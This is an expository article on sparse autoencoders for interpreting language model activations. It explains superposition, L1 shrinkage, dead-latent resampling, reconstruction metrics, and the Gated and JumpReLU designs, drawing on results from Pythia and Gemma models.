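# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models, and how they measure feature specificity across layers

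## What a sparse autoencoder does with a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. It rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs by analyzing its internal computation. Much of the method's value depends on specificity, which means whether a unit of the autoencoder is active only when one particular concept is present, and on whether that holds equally well in the model's early and late layers.

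### Tokens, layers and sites

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) step processes each position separately, passing the vector through simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

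An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one token position, at one point in this process. Researchers usually take activations from one of three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. The choice of site affects everything measured later. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single attention or MLP output is typically a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output is a small error in the stream, but a large error in the stream itself harms all later computation.

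### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many neurons in an MLP are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons seem the obvious things to study because each has a single value that rises and falls with the input, but knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active reveals little about what the model is processing.

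Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a feature, meaning a property that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A model could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly present too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because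 two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network. It had two dimensions for storing five features of differing importance, followed by a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were present often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses a version of this toy model with equally important features, calls the middle case partial representation. In this case, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their vectors overlap, but it still drops some.

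None of this proves that language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that feature directions can be at right angles to one another without aligning with the neurons. Each neuron then mixes several features even though no two features overlap.

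Bricken and colleagues describe another way neurons can become polysemantic, which doesn't require superposition. Take a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. This argument, together with failed attempts to train models whose neurons were easy to interpret, persuaded them to leave the language model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards.

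Superposition motivates sparse autoencoders, but their usefulness does not depend entirely on it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the model did part of its computation in some other form.

### Encoding and decoding one activation

The autoencoder's task is to output a copy of the activation it receives, after passing it through a hidden layer in which only a few units are active. Each unit of that layer is a latent. The number of latents, M, is the width of the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than n, the number of entries in the activation x. The encoder computes

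$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned vector that serves as a centre point for the activations. Each latent then takes a weighted sum of what remains, using its own row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, and adds its own bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$. The total is high when the activation points in the direction that the latent detects. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero. What comes out is a list of M latent activations, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder turns this list back into a vector with n entries:

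$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i, one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. To get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the decoder multiplies the direction of each active latent by that latent's activation, sums the results, and adds back the centre point.

Each latent thus has two sets of weights, encoder weights for detecting its feature and decoder weights for rebuilding the activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the two identical because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same, or nearly the same, as the direction that defines it. Bricken and colleagues let them differ. They found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which helps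 to stop one latent from firing on inputs that should activate another. In a comment published with their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that the two sets also differed in his own replication, with a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

Many different combinations of directions add up to the same x, so recovering M numbers from a vector with far fewer entries is feasible only if we assume that few of those numbers are non-zero. Even then, solving the problem exactly is computationally very hard, and the encoder's single step only approximates a solution. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model could never access, whereas the encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's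 MLP layers.

A latent is a part of the autoencoder, and a feature is something that the language model is supposed to represent. Lieberum and colleagues adopted the word "latent" to distinguish the two; earlier papers mostly used "feature" for both. Training does not compare latents with features, and nobody has a list of a language model's features to check the latents against. Researchers also have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively used the third.

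Researchers therefore interpret latents indirectly. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they usually collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly or intervene on the model along the latent's decoder direction. Good results on such tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

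### The training loss

To train an autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save the activations from one site, and adjust the autoencoder's weights to lower a loss. The language model's own weights stay frozen. The original recipe, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the baseline, uses

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The sum needs no absolute values because latent activations are never negative.

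The L1 penalty can favor a reconstruction that uses fewer latents. For example, let x = (3, 4), with all biases at zero. Using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the decoder can build x as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which takes two latents and has an L1 of 7. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), the decoder can build x as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which takes one latent and has an L1 of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second has the lower loss. No exact reconstruction can have a smaller L1, because when every direction has length 1, the latent activations must sum to at least the length of the vector they produce, and (3, 4) has length 5.

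In the same example, if (1, 0) and (0, 1) were two separate features of the language model that often occurred together, the loss would still be lower with a single latent for the pair. A latent may therefore combine features that the model represents separately. Bricken and colleagues faced this possibility when one of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. One latent for "the" and others for the kinds of text might seem more natural. They considered whether the L1 penalty had pushed the dictionary too far towards such combinations, but thought it likely that the model itself represents them to some extent.

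Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly than L1 does, but ordinary gradient-based training cannot use the count, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and has zero slope in between. L1 has a usable slope, but it penalizes the size of a latent's activation as well as its presence. This makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate activations, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

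The L1 penalty also fails to encourage sparsity unless the decoder directions have a fixed length. If (0.6, 0.8) in the example is replaced with (6, 8), a latent activation of 0.5 reproduces (3, 4) exactly, and the L1 falls from 5 to 0.5 with the same single latent active. Training could therefore push the penalty towards zero by shrinking the encoder's outputs and lengthening the decoder's directions, without making the activations any sparser. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues held every decoder direction at length 1. At first they reset the lengths after each training step. They got a slightly lower loss by removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder direction before each step.

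*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a later alternative, which multiplies each latent activation by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. For the direction (6, 8) with an activation of 0.5, that gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as before. Rescaling therefore no longer lowers the penalty, so the directions' lengths don't need to be constrained.

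### Dead latents and resampling

During training, some latents stop firing. If a latent's total is negative on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, so no gradient reaches the latent's weights and it keeps outputting zero. A dictionary with many of these dead latents is effectively much smaller than its stated width. When Cunningham and colleagues trained on MLP activations using a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP had neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to interpret.

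Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations, then drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of that loss. They scaled the drawn activation to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the latent's encoder weights the same direction, at a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero. They then cleared the optimiser's stored statistics for the changed weights. Resampling points dead latents toward activations where the autoencoder's loss is high, and the small encoder weights keep them from disturbing the other latents.

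Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable. It also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. Counting dead latents also misses some useless ones. Many of the dictionaries had a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely, in one case on about one token in ten million, and almost none of these had a discernible meaning. Later recipes reduced the need for resampling. *Jumping Ahead* could drop it from one of the designs it tested after switching to the length-weighted penalty.

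### The first two dictionaries for language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse dictionaries in the 1990s to study the visual cortex. In December 2022, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition. Two fuller papers followed in the autumn of 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues published first, in September. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the activation had entries, or 1,024 for the smaller model. Each training run took under an hour on a single graphics processor. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 describe it from passages on which it fired, then had GPT-3.5 use that description to predict where it would fire in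 other passages. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activations. On average, latents scored higher than individual entries of the activation, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis.

However, the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring may be at fault, because late latents can be more complex and are often easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so comparing layers requires other evidence.

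Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. They had the model complete sentences, such as one where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. They then ran the model on the sentence with a different name, copied latent activations from that run into the original run, and measured how close the output came to the output for the changed sentence. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to get equally close.

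Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a much smaller language model and much larger dictionaries. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, and they used the values of those neurons as the activation. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, each on 8 billion activations, and focused mostly on one with 4,096 latents. They chose a one-layer model partly because a latent's effect on the model's output is nearly linear and therefore easy to trace. They studied several latents closely, including one whose specificity to Arabic script they measured directly.

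### Scoring a reconstruction

Neither group reconstructed activations perfectly, and researchers now describe the gap with a handful of numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it measures sparsity. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures error in the activation itself:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

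where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the mean every time. It gives no indication of whether the language model uses the part that went missing.

The other two measures address that. Researchers splice the reconstruction into the language model in place of the original activation, let the model finish its computation, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The rise in its loss is the delta loss. Loss recovered compares this rise with the damage from zero-ablation, which replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

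$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Loss recovered can make an autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.1 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 12 when zeros replace them (zero-ablation). The autoencoder has recovered 1 − 0.1/10, or 99%, but the delta loss is 0.1, which may be a considerable loss of ability for a language model. The percentage is high mainly because zero-ablation raises the loss so much. At a site where zero-ablation raises the loss only to 2.5, the same delta loss would give 80%. Percentages from different sites or layers are therefore comparable only if zero-ablation does similar damage at each.

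Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their dictionary of 4,096 latents and 94.5% for a dictionary of 131,072. They called such figures overestimates, since a model without its MLP may be an especially bad baseline, and noted that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similar percentages. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a delta loss of about 0.47.

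Any measure of error should be reported with L0, because lowering λ lets more latents fire and makes the reconstruction more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied the penalty. The curve had no bend to suggest a natural number of active latents, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

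## The Gated autoencoder: separating detection from magnitude

An L1 penalty makes an autoencoder less accurate even when it could reconstruct an activation perfectly. In the simplest case, a single latent has to reproduce the value 1, using a decoder direction of length 1. A latent activation f of 1 does this exactly. With λ = 1, however, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

The slope of this loss is −2(1 − f) + 1, which is zero at f = 1/2. The loss there is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for the exact answer, so training converges to half the correct value. This is shrinkage, and it doesn't increase sparsity, because one latent is active either way.

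For any λ and any true strength g above λ/2, the same calculation gives f = g − λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so weak activations lose the largest fraction of their strength. A latent whose true strength is below λ/2 never fires.

### Measuring shrinkage and repairing it after training

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for this effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of each of the model's six layers, then compared the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

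A short reconstruction isn't proof of shrinkage, though. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder outputs (3, 0) because it has no latent for the second direction. The output is only 60% as long as the original, but the part that the autoencoder did rebuild has the right size. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on the Gated design, use a measure that separates the two problems. They call it the relative reconstruction bias, γ:

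$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

γ is the single number that minimizes the average squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. If γ is 1, rescaling doesn't help, and if it is below 1, the reconstructions are systematically too small. For the output (3, 0), the numerator and denominator are both 9, so γ is 1 and there is no shrinkage. In the one-latent example, where the autoencoder outputs 1/2 instead of 1, γ is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2.

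Wright and Sharkey tried to repair their autoencoders after training. They gave each latent an extra multiplier and trained these multipliers without the sparsity penalty, keeping the encoder frozen. On average, this lowered the squared error by 6%. It also removed 16% of the rise in perplexity that the reconstructions cause when they replace the language model's own activations. When they let the decoder change as well, these reductions rose to about 9% and 24%. Both repairs left each latent firing on exactly the same tokens as before. Training any part of the encoder without the penalty, however, made many more latents active on each token, which defeats the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

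The lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, has the same problem. Statisticians sometimes address it in a similar way, using the penalty to select variables and then refitting the regression on those variables without it.

The one-latent formula explains only part of what Wright and Sharkey saw. Weak latents needed larger multipliers, as the formula predicts. But the formula has no term for how often a latent fires, so frequency shouldn't affect the size of the correction. In layer 5, which they analyzed most closely, latents that fired more often also needed larger multipliers, with a correlation of 0.65 after controlling for strength.

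### Two paths through the encoder

The encoder detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly each one is active. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, and the penalty introduces error into the estimates of strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into a path for each task and penalized only the detection path.

The first path is the gate. It computes a total for each latent and converts it to 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise:

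$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad f_{\text{gate}}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0]$$

The second is the magnitude path, which has the same form as an ordinary encoder:

$$f_{\text{mag}}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

Each latent's activation is its gate multiplied by its magnitude. If the gate is 0, the magnitude has no effect on the output, and if it is 1, the magnitude passes unchanged to the decoder, which works as before.

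Two separate encoder matrices would make the autoencoder about 50% larger, so the two paths share their encoder directions. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ equals the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is a learned number for latent i. The exponential is always positive, so the two rows point the same way and differ only in length. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder of the same width, the Gated one has just two more parameters per latent, $r_i$ and a second bias.

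### Training the gate

The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x))\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|_2^2$$

Here $\tilde{f}(x)$ is the list of latent activations after gating. The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, which trains the magnitude path and the decoder. It cannot train the gate's decisions, because the gate's output changes only in jumps, so no gradient passes back through it. The shared directions still receive a gradient through the magnitude path, but the gate's own bias receives none from this term.

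An L1 penalty on the gate's output of zeros and ones would also give the gate no gradient, so the second term penalizes the positive part of π, the total before the step function. The gradient from this penalty can only push the gate's bias down, towards closing the gate. Another part of the loss has to push the gate open when the latent is useful.

The third term, the auxiliary term, decodes the positive totals as if they were latent activations and measures the error of this second reconstruction. If a gate is closed when its latent is needed to reconstruct an activation, the error grows, so training pushes the total up.

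In the one-latent example with λ = 1, the second and third terms add up to π + (1 − π)², the same loss as at the start of the section. The gate's total therefore settles at 1/2. This is still too low as an estimate of strength, but the gate opens for any positive total. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can output the correct value of 1. With both biases at zero, it does this by doubling the gate's total, so r = ln 2.

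The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the term's gradient cannot change the real decoder. The L1 penalty acts directly on the totals in this term and shrinks them. If the decoder also learned from these totals, the penalty would indirectly affect the dictionary's directions, which the design is supposed to prevent.

Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation in each training step. Training time usually increases by much less, because much of it is spent running the language model or reading saved activations from disk.

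### Gating as a threshold

Because the two paths share their directions, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a different activation function. Let w be one latent's row of gate weights, set $b_{\text{dec}}$ to zero for simplicity, and write z for the total in the magnitude path:

$$z = e^{r}\, w \cdot x + b_{\text{mag}}$$

The gate opens when w · x is greater than $-b_{\text{gate}}$. Multiplying both sides by $e^{r}$ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ turns this into a condition on z:

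$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - e^{r}\, b_{\text{gate}}$$

The latent's activation is therefore z when z exceeds both θ and zero, and 0 otherwise. This function is called a JumpReLU because, when θ is positive, the output jumps from 0 to θ.

For a latent with r = 0, a gate bias of −0.5 and a magnitude bias of 0, the formula gives θ = 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The table compares this latent with two ordinary ReLU latents that have the same weights.

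| Weighted sum w · x | ReLU, bias 0 | ReLU, bias −0.5 | Gated, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A ReLU latent can set the weak input of 0.3 to zero only by also subtracting 0.5 from every input above the threshold. The Gated latent sets the weak input to zero and leaves the stronger inputs unchanged.

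Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy model, written by Neel Nanda, to show why this should matter in a language model. When a feature is absent, the weighted sum for its latent is rarely exactly zero, because other features interfere. In the toy model, the sum then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The feature is present half the time, and the sum then varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU latent that starts firing at 0 measures strength correctly but fires on half the cases where the feature is absent. One that starts at 1 fires on only about 16% of those cases, but it turns a weighted sum of 2 into 1. Doubling its output corrects that value but distorts others, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. A Gated latent can start firing at 1 and still output the full weighted sum.

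Nobody had checked the toy model against real activations, and it could be wrong. If it is right, it may help explain a common finding about specificity, that a latent's strong activations match one concept while its weak ones are noisy, as with the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculated that ReLU latents activate weakly on some interference because a higher threshold would distort their strong activations, and because L1 penalizes small false activations only slightly. They hoped that Gated latents would have less of this noise.

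### Results on three language models

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated autoencoders with baseline autoencoders, which use the ReLU and L1 recipe, on three language models. They used the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer model, because this was the closest match to the earlier work of Bricken and colleagues. At five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, they trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Because a Gated autoencoder takes more compute to train, they gave the baselines 50% more latents. In Gemma-7B, each baseline had 196,608 latents and each Gated autoencoder had 131,072.

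They trained several autoencoders of each type at each site, with different values of λ, and plotted loss recovered against L0. At many sites, the Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the baselines for the same loss recovered. The table shows pairs with similar loss recovered at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The delta losses are relative to the model's normal loss of 2.5426.

| Site | Type | L0 | Loss recovered | Delta loss | γ |
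|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Baseline | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.486 | 0.879 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| MLP output | Baseline | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.019 | 0.894 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 0.018 | 1.004 |
| Attention output | Baseline | 97.3 | 92.52% | 0.002 | 0.878 |
| Attention output | Gated | 55.2 | 92.72% | 0.002 | 0.994 |

The residual-stream pair has the highest loss recovered and by far the largest delta loss. A delta loss of 0.49 raises the model's perplexity from about 12.7 to 20.7, which is a serious loss of ability. Loss recovered is high only because zero-ablation raises the loss to 19.6 at this site, compared with 2.57 at the attention output. The Gated autoencoder is much sparser than the baseline here, but neither reproduces the residual stream well enough to preserve the model's predictions.

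Gating largely removed shrinkage. At the attention output of layer 20, γ stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 for the Gated autoencoders. For the baselines, it rose from 0.715 at an L0 of 10.8 to 0.895 at an L0 of 330, so shrinkage was worst in the sparsest baselines.

The improvement in sparsity and accuracy was less uniform. The main text reports it at every site, but an appendix notes an exception at one of Gemma-7B's MLP-output or residual-stream sites. Some of the largest gaps may also have a cause other than gating. In the residual stream at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, the Gated autoencoders recovered 82% to 90% of the loss, while the baselines recovered 39% to 62%. But only 1% to 3% of the baselines' latents were alive, compared with about 30% of the Gated autoencoders' latents. The baselines had mostly failed to train at that layer, so the gap is weak evidence of how much gating helps a dictionary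 that is working properly.

Loss recovered was above 100% for the attention output at layer 27. The researchers used text that differed from Gemma's own training data, and on this text, replacing the attention output with its average improved the model's predictions. An autoencoder could therefore score well at this site without capturing much of the activation.

### Human ratings

The researchers also ran a blinded rating study to test whether people could understand the latents, since a sparser reconstruction is of little use to interpretability if they can't. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw latents in random order and did not know the type of autoencoder, the site or the layer. The exception was Gemma-7B's attention latents, which they rated separately because of a debugging problem. For each latent, raters looked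 for an explanation of when it fired, especially in the text that activated it most strongly, and then marked it as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared Gated and baseline latents that had the same rater, model, site and layer. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave a p-value of .060, just above the usual cutoff of .05. The separate p-values for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B were .15 and .13.

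The interval runs from no difference to a modest advantage for Gated latents, so the sparser reconstructions are unlikely to have made the latents much harder to interpret. The results don't establish that Gated latents are easier to interpret. Most of the advantage came from MLP outputs, where Gated latents scored 0.40 higher (p = .003). The difference was 0.05 on attention outputs and −0.07 on the residual stream. Many later studies examine features in the residual stream, so the favorable average may not apply to them.

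All the raters were the paper's authors or their colleagues, and there were signs that they applied different standards. Ratings differed between layers in Gemma-7B (p = .003), but not detectably in Pythia-2.8B (p = .57). The Gemma-7B ratings did not rise or fall steadily with depth. Each layer had only 48 rated latents, spread over three sites and two types of autoencoder, which is too few to conclude much about any single layer.

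### Where the improvement comes from

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested on GELU-1L how much of the improvement comes from no longer underestimating activations. They took trained baseline autoencoders, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and bias for the magnitude of each latent. This is close to Wright and Sharkey's repair, and it produces an autoencoder with the same structure as a Gated one. It removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in loss recovered between the baseline and Gated autoencoders. Most of the improvement must therefore come from training with the gate in place, which leads to better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both.

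To find out which, they kept each dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches step by step for a good combination of a limited number of directions. Gated dictionaries gave slightly better reconstructions than baseline dictionaries at most levels of sparsity. However, the best baseline dictionary, from an autoencoder trained to an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, trained to an L0 of about 20. The Gated encoder also came closer than the baseline encoder to the results of gradient pursuit. These findings suggest that much of the improvement comes from choosing which latents to use, and a smaller part from the dictionary.

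They also changed the parts of the Gated design one at a time. Letting the auxiliary term update the decoder reduced performance, which supports the decision to freeze the copy. Removing the multiplier $e^{r_i}$ slightly reduced performance. Giving the two paths entirely separate weights also slightly reduced it, even though this version has more freedom to fit the data. Sharing the directions therefore saves parameters with no apparent loss of performance. All of these tests used the one-layer model, and the results could differ in larger ones.

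### Caveats and later designs

Some of the reported advantage may arise because L0 counts every active latent equally, however weak its activation. Baseline autoencoders tend to have many latents with very low activations, which raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. A Gated autoencoder's thresholds remove such activations automatically. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the weakest activations of a trained baseline might close part of the gap. They did not test this, so the claim of half the L0 applies to baselines without such pruning.

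Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that the method assumes a language model's computation is sparse and linear. An autoencoder will express activations as sparse sums of directions whether or not the model works that way, so a good reconstruction is not evidence for the assumption. If the assumption is false, the decomposition might lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how the model computes.

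Another concern is that the gate contains a step function, which the language model does not. A more flexible encoder might fit the activations in ways unrelated to the model's own computation. The researchers saw no sign of this in tests on held-out text or in human ratings, but neither test checks whether the latents correspond to quantities the model uses. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates a latent's effect by adding up gradients along a path between two activations, can also miss the effect of the step's sudden jump.

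The Gated design clearly improved on the L1 baseline in 2024, but later designs have outperformed it. Within months, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Jumping Ahead* that learning each latent's threshold directly reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations more faithfully than gating did at the same sparsity.

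## The JumpReLU autoencoder: learning a threshold for each latent

A Gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold for each latent, but training it takes an auxiliary loss and a second run of the decoder. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a way to learn the thresholds directly. Each latent computes one weighted sum, its pre-activation z, and has one positive threshold θ. Its activation is

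$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where H is the step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. As in the Gated design, a threshold of 0.5 would turn interference near 0.3 into zero and leave a true value of 1.0 unchanged.

### Penalizing the number of active latents

The loss penalizes L0 itself, the number of active latents, where earlier designs used L1 as a substitute:

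$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0, \qquad \|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent i. Each active latent adds λ to the loss, however strongly it fires, so the penalty does not push the autoencoder to underestimate activations.

If a single latent has to reproduce a value g on its own, firing removes an error of g² and adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the loss whenever g is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.25, the best threshold is 0.5. An L1 penalty also sets weak activations to zero, but it subtracts λ/2 from all the others.

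### Finding a slope where there is none

Gradient descent seems unable to train the threshold θ. If θ is 0.5 and the latent's pre-activation is 0.6, raising θ to 0.51 changes neither the output nor the penalty, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero. The same is true if the pre-activation is 0.3. The loss stays constant until θ crosses the pre-activation, and then it jumps.

The average loss over many activations changes gradually, however. Suppose that 200 out of a million activations have a pre-activation between 0.50 and 0.51. Raising the threshold to 0.51 switches the latent off on those 200, which lowers the penalty and changes the reconstruction error. Raising it half as far switches the latent off on about half as many. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this expected loss:

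$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold, so it measures how common borderline cases are. The reconstruction term $I_i$ is the error that the latent removes by firing in a borderline case, and λ is what firing costs. (Exactly at the threshold, the formula counts the latent as half active when computing $\hat{x}$.)

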